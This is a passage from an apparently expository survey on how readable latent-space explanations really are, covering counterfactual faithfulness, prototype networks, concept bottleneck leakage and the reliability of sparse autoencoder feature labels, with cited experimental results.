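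Members of the same group later tried to make the latent space itself readable. *Understanding and Exploiting the Latent Space to improve Machine Learning models eXplainability* (Bodria, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Guidotti helped supervise, proposes a latent space that is interpretable by design. ILLUME has a similar aim.

### How often are plausible counterfactuals unfaithful?

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it looks like a draw from the real data in the target class, and faithful if it looks like a draw from what the explained model has learned about that class. To try to measure faithfulness, they generate samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them, with some added noise, to raise the model's score for the class. They then measure the average distance between the counterfactual and these samples.

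They compared three approaches. The direct search changes the input features. REVISE, a close relative of Latent-CF, searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Their own method, ECCCo, also changes the input features, but favours inputs that are typical of the target class according to the model being explained. A variant of ECCCo uses principal component analysis to restrict the search to the data's main directions. The table gives their results for Californian housing data, where lower numbers are better.

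| Explained model | Search | Distance from real data | Distance from the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Direct | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo, main directions only | 1.20 | 3.88 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | Direct | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
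| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo, main directions only | 0.60 | 1.28 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE nearly halved the counterfactuals' distance from real data but barely reduced their distance from the model's own samples. The autoencoder made the counterfactuals look more realistic but not much more faithful to the model. For the networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, REVISE's counterfactuals were about as faithful as ECCCo's.

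Restricting ECCCo to the main directions made it less faithful for the ordinary networks and more faithful for the others. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that fragile models are sensitive to the variation that the restriction leaves out, which would be an example of the lender's problem in real data.

The differences in faithfulness are modest, and the measure favours ECCCo because ECCCo optimises nearly the same quantity. Also, a classifier only has to tell classes apart, so it's debatable whether the inputs it scores most highly are the right standard. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that making explanations more realistic also makes them more faithful.

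Many designers still optimise for realism. In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) add a loss term that rewards latent vectors with a high estimated probability in the target class. They measure whether the decision flipped, how realistic the images were, how close they were to the originals, and how long the search took, but they do not measure faithfulness.

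On photographs of faces, REVISE ranked best of the three methods compared on one measure of realism, the probability of its latent vectors, but by far the worst on a standard measure of image realism. It scored 443 on the latter, compared with 105 and 124 for the others, where lower is better. A latent vector can evidently be rated probable and still decode into an unrealistic image.

### Do better image generators solve the problem?

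Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, so many recent explainers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step. The explainer uses the classifier's gradients to steer these steps towards the target class. The images are much sharper, but the generator still determines what a realistic change looks like. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether such an image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about images, or an accident of the search.

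ACE, a diffusion method, generates a counterfactual, marks the regions that changed most, and repeats the process using those regions as a mask. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, argues that this mask shows where the diffusion model made its largest edits, which may not be the regions the detector uses. It instead takes the regions from the detector's explanation map.

A stronger generator can also make faithfulness harder to measure. *GRAIL* (2026) explains classifiers of time series by replacing parts of a series with generated values. It tests faithfulness by contrasting realistic replacements with unrealistic ones, and more powerful generators make that contrast less clear while raising the score. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also unreliable on the kinds of data where the explanations scored as most faithful.

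### How the methods' defenders can answer

One reply is that the lender's autoencoder failed because its training ignored the lender. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include the classifier in the training. They split the latent numbers into a few that should affect the classifier's output and others that only help to describe the data. Training maximises

C + λ·D

C measures how much the first group reveals about the classifier's output, D measures how well the generated data match real data, and λ sets the balance between them. They prove that, for a classifier that adds up weighted features and data that vary equally in all directions, the best single factor points along the classifier's weights. For the lender, that direction is (1, 3). Moving in that direction from (2, 0) leads to (2.3, 0.9), so x2 accounts for most of the change.

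The method also did well on a classifier that distinguishes threes from eights. Changing one latent number turned one digit into the other, while changing the remaining seven altered features such as slant and thickness without affecting the classifier's output.

But involving the classifier rewards the autoencoder for fooling it, as happened with Martinsson's X-rays. The term D should discourage this if λ is large enough, although Martinsson's penalty for poor copies had a similar purpose and wasn't enough. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concede that explanation methods risk giving people a "deceptively incomplete understanding". They add that this may be especially true of their own method, because it relies on neural networks that are hard to understand.

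Another approach is to keep the encoder but check every change. Bender and colleagues' DiDAE moves an image along one latent direction at a time and decodes the result. It counts a direction as important only if the real classifier changes its answer and the new image has moved along the intended direction. They applied it to a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. DiDAE found one direction related to the tracks among the 6,144 available, with 40 confirmed changes in the classifier's answer. The before-and-after images showed that this direction represented a view straight down a receding track, not rails in general. One round of retraining against this shortcut raised average accuracy across groups of images with and without it from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

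These checks address much of the worry about entangled changes and copying errors, but they work less well against omissions. The railway classifier was built on the image encoder DINOv3, while the directions came from a different encoder, CLIP. If the classifier relied on something that CLIP does not represent, none of the 6,144 directions would reveal it. The lender's misleading counterfactual would also pass such a check, because raising x1 to 5 does change the decision.

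## Does what looks similar to a prototype network look similar to a person?

Prototype networks that show people real photographs avoid the errors a decoder can introduce when it draws a counterfactual. PrototypeDL, an early design, needed a decoder to display its prototypes, and the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which needs no decoder. ProtoPNet identifies a bird by comparing parts of the bird's photograph with parts of training photographs, and its explanations show the matching parts side by side.

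ProtoPNet compares latent vectors, while the person reading the explanation compares pictures. Two patches can be close in latent space without looking alike, and vice versa. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap. The wider it is, the less the person can learn about the decision from the paired pictures.

### From photograph to species

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The network classifies a new photograph in four steps:

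1. The encoder turns the photograph, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 by 7 latent vectors. Each vector has between 128 and 512 numbers and corresponds to one square patch of the photograph.
2. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total. It calculates the squared distance, d, from every prototype to all 49 patch vectors.
3. It converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
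4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The similarity score is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, distances of 0, 0.1 and 1 give scores of about 9.2, 2.4 and 0.7. The score is very sensitive close to the prototype. Reducing d from 0.01 to 0.001, for example, raises it from 4.6 to 6.8.

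In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against one of the species' prototypes and its wing scored 4.4 against another. The arithmetic that turns these scores into a total for the species is easy to follow. The last stage of training also pushes the weights between a prototype and all other species towards zero, so a species' total comes mostly from similarity to its own prototypes.

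ProtoPNet gained this readability with little loss of accuracy. Across six encoders, its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same encoder without prototypes.

### How a vector becomes a picture

During most of training, a prototype can move anywhere in latent space. The loss pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The resulting vector may not correspond to any photograph, and ProtoPNet has no decoder to turn it into an image.

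Chen and colleagues therefore add a step called projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then identical to the encoder's output for one patch of one photograph, so they can display it by showing that patch.

They also prove that projection doesn't change a correct and confident prediction if the prototypes move only a little. But the proof doesn't establish which properties of the patch the encoder has recorded. Suppose an encoder describes each patch with two numbers, for how yellow it is and how stripy. A yellow wing with faint stripes and an autumn leaf might both be at (0.9, 0.2). If the wing becomes a prototype, the leaf is at distance 0 from it and gets the highest possible similarity score.

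Such mismatches seem uncommon with ordinary photographs. When Chen and colleagues looked up the patches nearest to a prototype, they generally found the same part of the same species, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species mostly showed background, and an automatic procedure could remove them.

### Two ways for the comparison to fail

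Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, set out a condition that such explanations have to meet:

ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar ⇔ a person would call them similar

The arrow means "if and only if". Hoffmann and colleagues argue that pointing out a resemblance explains a decision only to someone who would also see it. If people and the network judge similarity differently, a user would have to interpret the latent vectors, which nobody can read.

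They tested each direction of the condition with a separate experiment on CUB-200-2011. For both, they trained ProtoPNets with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 encoders.

The "head on stomach" experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. It then added a perturbation calculated to lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it somewhere else. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference too small for people to see. In one published example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher score than before. The network still named the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the change.

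Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by trying to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They moved at least one in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93 per cent with ResNet-34. This is a generous measure, because moving one prototype was enough and the new location did not have to look absurd.

*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) had already reported a similar weakness in PrototypeDL. For one handwritten 2, the nearest prototype was a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After a perturbation, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still answered 2. PrototypeDL nevertheless perfectly satisfied a stability requirement that other researchers had proposed for self-explaining models, because the weights it uses to turn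 distances into an answer are constant. The requirement covered only those weights, not the encoder.

Both of these failures require someone to design a perturbation, but Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment does not. They saved the training photographs for 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, as heavily compressed JPEG files at 20 per cent quality. The compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident if a developer collects photographs of different classes from different sources.

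They then compared the scores for test photographs of the species whose images had been compressed, with and without compression. The two versions of each photograph look almost the same to a person. The compressed versions matched the prototypes strongly, in places that made sense to a person. Without compression, the scores fell sharply, and different prototypes often scored highest.

The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts. They classified 80 to 82 per cent of the test photographs correctly when the same 100 species were compressed as in training, but only 45 to 50 per cent when none were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the first 100 must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The explanations did not show this, so a user would see two matching heads and conclude that the shape or colour of the head had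 determined the classification.

### Colour, shape or texture?

A person and a network can also agree that two patches are similar, but for different reasons. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prototype showing a white pelican's head. The network might be matching the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. The similarity score is a single number, so it doesn't show which of these the network matched.

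To find out, they made five altered versions of each photograph, with weaker contrast, weaker saturation, shifted hues, warped shapes or smoothed texture. For each version they calculated

importance = score of the original − score of the altered version

at the same patch. If shifting the hues barely changes the score, hue matters little for that match.

They applied the method to a ProtoPNet that classified 78.3 per cent of birds correctly, and several prototypes were misleading. One showed red webbed feet, which a person would probably take to mean webbed feet in general. But hue mattered most, and the prototype also matched the red feet of birds from other species. Another seemed to show a red eye but also matched birds with black eyes, because the network was responding to the light and dark stripes around the eye. These mismatches occurred with ordinary photographs, without any attack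 or compression.

The method has limits. Smoothing the texture can also blur shapes. The researchers chose the five properties because they matter to human vision, so the list leaves out things like JPEG artefacts.

Later work has not closed this gap. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on these networks and lists the unclear meaning of similarity scores as an open problem. In one of its examples, a network gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993, out of 1, to pairs of patches that may not look alike to people. User studies have also found a mismatch between human and network judgements of similarity.

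Elhadri and colleagues describe several partial remedies. Showing many patches for each prototype gives people more evidence, but they still have to guess what the patches have in common. A network called LucidPPN separates colour from other visual features, but does not separate shape from texture. Developers could also use a vision-language model to describe the match in words. The description would reflect the features that model detects in the patches, which may not be the ones the prototype network used.

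Putting a similarity score into words can also make it look clearer than it is. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) builds a classifier for gut images on top of an existing encoder. The classifier translates similarity to each prototype into "Low", "Med" or "High" and produces rules with conditions such as "Abnormal: High". A doctor can look at the training patch nearest to the prototype. The rule is easy to read, but "High" means only that two latent vectors are close, and the doctor has to work out what they share.

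### The highlighted patch may be the wrong one

To show which part of a photograph matched a prototype, ProtoPNet takes the 7 by 7 grid of scores, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels. This assumes that each vector describes only the patch at its own position. But in the last layers of a deep encoder, a vector may depend on pixels from anywhere in the photograph.

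*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tested the display in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, by deleting the pixels marked as most important. If the display is faithful, the similarity score should collapse. For ProtoTree's matches on bird photographs, the score averaged 95 per cent of its original value as up to 2 per cent of the image was deleted. The average was 65 per cent when the pixels were chosen by tracing the score back through the encoder instead.

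An inaccurate display can make a sound network look biased. With ProtoTree's own display, 35.4 per cent of the prototypes and 51.9 per cent of the matching patches in test photographs seemed to show background instead of the bird. With the more faithful method, both figures were 0.5 per cent. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because its photographs were cropped closely around the bird, leaving little background.

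In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) left the pixels inside the box alone and searched for changes outside it that would lower the score of the best-matching prototype. If the network used only what was in the box, changes outside it would have no effect. In ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7 per cent on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent.

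They also tried to fix the problem by changing how the networks are trained. Their remedy covers random rectangular areas of the training photographs. It also runs each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalises any change in the scores. The table shows the best version of this remedy for ProtoPNet and three related networks. Accuracy is measured on unaltered photographs.

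| Network | Fall in score, usual training | Fall in score, with remedy | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The remedy worked well for three of the four networks and did not reduce accuracy. The results come from a deliberate search, so the usual training may cause fewer problems in everyday photographs than the first column suggests.

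*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a classifier that divides the object into parts and calculates each part's contribution using only the patches that belong to it. The contributions add up exactly to the total score. A user can tell which part each contribution came from, but not whether colour, shape or texture produced it, because each contribution still depends on the cosine similarity between two latent vectors.

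### What newer measurements add

Researchers now often measure whether a prototype matches just one part of the object. *ProtoQuant* (2026) counts how many of the ten patches most similar to a prototype show the same labelled part, such as a wing. It also uses the measures that Sacha and colleagues developed. *OPAL* (2026) reports whether a prototype matches the same part across photographs of its class (consistency) and whether it still does so under small disturbances (stability).

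The *OPAL* experiments also show that accuracy is a poor guide to prototype quality. Removing two components that keep the prototypes distinct and tied to a single region left accuracy intact but made consistency and stability markedly worse. These two measures need labelled parts, which only one of the study's five fine-grained datasets, CUB-200-2011, has. Even a prototype that matches the wing every time could be responding to something about the wing that a viewer wouldn't guess.

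In *Diverse by Design* (2026), a ProtoPNet for detecting faked faces classified 93.24 per cent of the images correctly with two prototypes on the cheeks and eight on the background. A redesigned network with prototypes on six regions of the face did about equally well. The ProtoPNet may have been relying on the background, or the prototypes may have been wrongly located. The study locates prototypes by where their scores are highest, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found that maps of such scores can point to the background by mistake.

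### Can training bring the two kinds of similarity together?

Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. It reduced the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack from 99.5 to 34 per cent with ResNet-18, and from 93 to 27 per cent with ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with ResNet-18, and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with ResNet-34. Few developers would accept such a large loss of accuracy when the attack still succeeds about 30 per cent of the time.

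The JPEG problem was easier to reduce. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed half of the training photographs at random, regardless of species, compression no longer helped to identify the bird. Accuracy was 74 to 78 per cent whether or not the test photographs were compressed, and the scores became much less erratic, though some of the problem remained. But developers can use this fix only if they know about the artefact in advance.

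PIP-Net, which Nauta later developed with other colleagues, applies this idea more widely. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains that each number in a PIP-Net patch vector is the score for one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. An encoder that produces 768 numbers per patch can therefore have up to 768 prototypes. The softmax function converts the numbers for each patch into positive shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one prototype leaves less for the others.

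PIP-Net then keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes, it calculates the score for class c as

score(c) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s is a prototype's highest share and w is its weight for that class. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class, and most weights are zero. If no prototype matches confidently, the network can decline to answer.

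The training is meant to make the prototypes match human judgement. Before PIP-Net learns any classes, its encoder sees pairs of altered copies of the same image, for instance with different colours. Baniecki and Biecek write the full loss as

L = λ_C L_C + λ_A L_A + λ_U L_U

L_C penalises wrong classifications. L_A penalises the encoder if it assigns the same patch to different prototypes in the two copies, and L_U prevents it from using only a few prototypes for everything. The λs set the balance between these terms. Researchers call this contrastive training.

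Contrastive training should help with pairs that look alike to people but not to the network, as in the JPEG experiment, if the designers include the relevant alteration in training. It helps less with patches that share a prototype but don't look alike to people. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, says that users frequently encounter prototypes without a clear concept behind them. Elhadri and colleagues credit PIP-Net with prototypes that fit human intuition better, but note that it still provides no description of what they mean.

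Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and describe their paper as "a call for caution". They point out that anyone can see the mistake when a network matches a bird's head to a stomach, but a similar mistake in a medical scan would be much harder to spot.

Prototypes can also expose a network's errors. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions in which one prototype showed coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who looked at that prototype could see that the network had learned a shortcut. This works if the shortcut is visible in the image patch and nobody has replaced the prototypes or planted a backdoor. However, a doctor looking at the same display would not have noticed compression artefacts.

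## Do named concepts make the encoder readable?

With a prototype network, people have to guess what two patches have in common. In a concept bottleneck model, each number has a name, such as "blue wings", so its intended meaning is clear. The number may still carry other information, depending on how developers trained the encoder.

### Reading and correcting a concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues turned ordinary image networks into concept models. They resized one layer to give one number per concept, and added a training term that compares each number with a human label. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

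The best concept models were about as accurate as standard networks. Their average error on the 0-to-3 arthritis scale was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. On birds, the best concept model was right 80 per cent of the time and the standard network 82 per cent.

Named concepts are attractive mainly because they let people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change the model's value for that concept, and the network will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

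For one version, however, supplying the true concepts made the grades slightly worse. To see how this can happen, we need to distinguish three ways of training these models:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the final step separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns first, and the final step then learns from the encoder's predicted scores.
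- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The version that got worse used joint training with a small λ, so accurate concepts counted for little.

### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have blue wings, and "blue wings" is a model's only concept. The concept's true value is 1 for both species, so it cannot distinguish them. An encoder that detected only wing colour might give all of these birds a score of 0.81.

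A jointly trained encoder can do better by also looking at the beak. It gives A a score of 0.83 and B a score of 0.79, and the final step calculates

100 × (score − 0.81)

The result is +2 for A and −2 for B. The usual conversion to probabilities gives the right species 88 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

With the standard formula, −ln(score), the average concept loss rises only from 0.2107 to 0.2110, while the task loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Training will therefore favour the second encoder unless λ is enormous. A person who checks the concepts will see "blue wings" for both species, which is correct.

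Researchers call this leakage because the score carries information that its name does not cover. Leakage can also make a correction backfire. A user who sees that a B has blue wings might replace 0.79 with the true value of 1. The final step then gives 100 × 0.19 = 19, and the network assigns a probability of almost 1 to the bird being an A.

### The first evidence of leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested the X-ray models by training them with one concept at a time. If the score carried information only about its concept, the model should predict the arthritis grade no better than a model given the concept's true value. The table shows the error in the predicted grade. The middle column gives the range across the ten concepts.

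| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any single concept worked almost as well as all ten, so its value must have contained far more information than its name suggests. With the other two methods, performance stayed close to what the true concept values allowed. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that achieves the goals of concept models.

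Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that affected each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They acknowledge that the heat maps may be partly at fault. But the labels could also be responsible, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes. An encoder can then score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow, even in a photograph where the wings are hidden.

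Sequential training can also leak information, even though the encoder finishes learning before the final step begins. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with an encoder trained on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. A second network then used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. It was right 69 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 50 per cent.

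Training had not rewarded the encoder for recording whether a digit was odd. The information came from the way classifiers produce probabilities. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Two such distances indicate roughly where the image lies among all the others, and the second network used that information.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried two remedies:

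- They added an unlabelled number to absorb whatever the named concepts left out. It did not consistently pick up the missing concept, and sometimes picked up the named ones.
- They tested a method that makes the concept scores uncorrelated. Information still leaked, because uncorrelated numbers can depend on each other. If a number is equally often positive and negative, for example, it can be uncorrelated with its own square.

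### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure a concept's leakage as

(I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y)

and count negative values as zero. Here y is the right answer, c is the concept's true value and ĉ is the predicted score. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the example of the two species, the true value reveals nothing about the answer and the score reveals everything, so leakage is 1, the maximum.

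Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted both the concepts and the task with at least 99 per cent accuracy on an artificial data set. When they replaced the models' predicted concepts with the true ones, one model remained accurate, but the other's task accuracy fell to 30 percentage points below what the true concepts allowed.

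Missing concepts are a major cause of leakage. Removing some concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Designers choose weighted sums to make the final step readable, but using one for a task that needed a more complicated formula increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. A larger λ generally reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports a score of 0.002 for one of them, against 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. That design scores low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Leakage estimates can also depend on how they are calculated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed another measure and found that its stability varied with the classifier they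 used to calculate it.

The simplest remedy is to train the two parts independently and round every score to yes or no. Both 0.83 and 0.79 then become 1, and the final step has never learned to use the difference. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training goal does not prevent a concept's number from encoding the entire image, as long as the concept can still be recovered from it. They add a penalty that pulls the number towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, along with random noise that should mask differences as small as 0.04.

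These remedies limit what a score can pass on to the final step, but not which properties of the image produce the score. For example, a "blue wings" score could still round to 1 because of the beak.

### Should designers accept some leakage?

A list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters for a task, so a model without leakage may be much less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows this in a bird identification task with only 22 concepts. A model trained independently identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. Another model, which had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts, identified 73.3 per cent and predicted the concepts almost as well.

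Models with so much spare capacity often ignore corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an extra training term that penalises the model if it still gives the wrong answer after the true concepts are inserted. The model then learns to use the named concepts where they help and the unlabelled numbers for the rest. With the extra term, about four of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with only two without the term.

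This is a good argument for building such models, but a weaker one for relying on their explanations. Hundreds of small weights can together affect a decision more than five large ones, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy had to come from something other than the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain the decision, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts.

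How much the missing part matters depends on the use. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the score for tumour grade also carries some information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

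### When CLIP supplies the scores

Labelling thousands of images with dozens of concepts is expensive, so many developers now use other models to do it. A language model lists concepts that might be useful, and CLIP, an encoder that matches images with captions, turns each concept into a latent vector. An image's score for "blue wings" is the similarity between the vector for that concept and the vector for the image. Baniecki and Biecek credit this approach with extending concept models to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 categories.

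The concept is in effect a prototype made from a phrase instead of an image patch. Its name is readable, but its score measures closeness in latent space, as ProtoPNet's does. CLIP learned from captions, so a photograph of a blue jay could score highly for "blue wings" even if the bird's wings are hidden.

The scores can also leak information without relying on fine differences in decimals. Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers, with "blue wings" at (1, 0), "long beak" at (0.6, 0.8) and an image at (a, b). The image's scores are then a and 0.6a + 0.8b. The final step already has a, and it can recover b by subtracting 0.6 times the first score from the second and dividing by 0.8, so the two scores together contain the whole latent vector.

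Any two phrases whose vectors point in different directions would do the same, even phrases unrelated to birds. With real encoders, once there are as many sufficiently different concepts as latent dimensions, a weighted sum of concept scores can reproduce any weighted sum of the latent numbers. In Mahinpei and colleagues' models, leakage similarly grew with the number of concepts, even when the concepts were random and meaningless.

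Parisini and colleagues expect CLIP-based models to leak information in much the same way as sequentially trained ones, but they did not measure this leakage. They suggest testing such models on data with human concept labels. Until someone tests a particular model this way, good accuracy is weak evidence that it relies on the concepts it displays.

### Sparse autoencoders get their names afterwards

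Concept bottleneck models at least use the names during training. Sparse autoencoders, which people use to study the activations of language models, get theirs later. If a is an activation and â is its copy, the standard loss is

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is a learned direction, each z is a non-negative number giving how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant vector. The first term penalises poor copies of the activation, and the second encourages the autoencoder to leave most directions inactive. There are usually many more directions than numbers in the activation. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

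Neither formula includes the concept labels, which developers usually have a language model write afterwards. Swapping the labels "legal language" and "percentage signs" would not change the loss.

Developers do test labels separately. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes one common test, in which a language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the direction. This would catch the swapped labels. But it only tests whether the label predicts when the direction is active, and the explained model may not use the direction for anything.

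A label can also fit most passages but fail on some obvious ones. A direction for words that start with L may stay inactive for "lion" because another direction has come to represent that word. Someone who saw the inactive direction would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a low loss leads to the right directions by creating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, and each explained 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of directions to be active at once, recovered 43 per cent.

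### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with the best available feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that rebuild the activation.

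Two runs on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their features, and two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one run's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a direction for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the direction's label predicted its activity well. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never learn that the citation feature existed. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that the explained model lacks a concept.

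The instability depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders trained with the loss above agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found more than 90 per cent of features in common, but larger ones agreed less. Higher agreement does not imply greater accuracy, since TopK recovered the most features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional performance does not guarantee reproducible features.

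### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, which removed everything the models had learned about language. For the larger models, the labels for the autoencoders' features still often predicted when those features were active about as well as labels for the properly trained versions did. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise instead of words, and there the labels did little better than chance.

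This is likely because text already has a structure that a random network can pass on. Any particular word appears only occasionally and produces a similar pattern in the network each time. An autoencoder can find that pattern and a language model can label it correctly, but the label describes the text, not anything the network has learned to do.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. This shows that a high average label score is easy to get. It doesn't prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing useful, because the 0.8 limit still leaves some room to learn.

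### What the defenders answer

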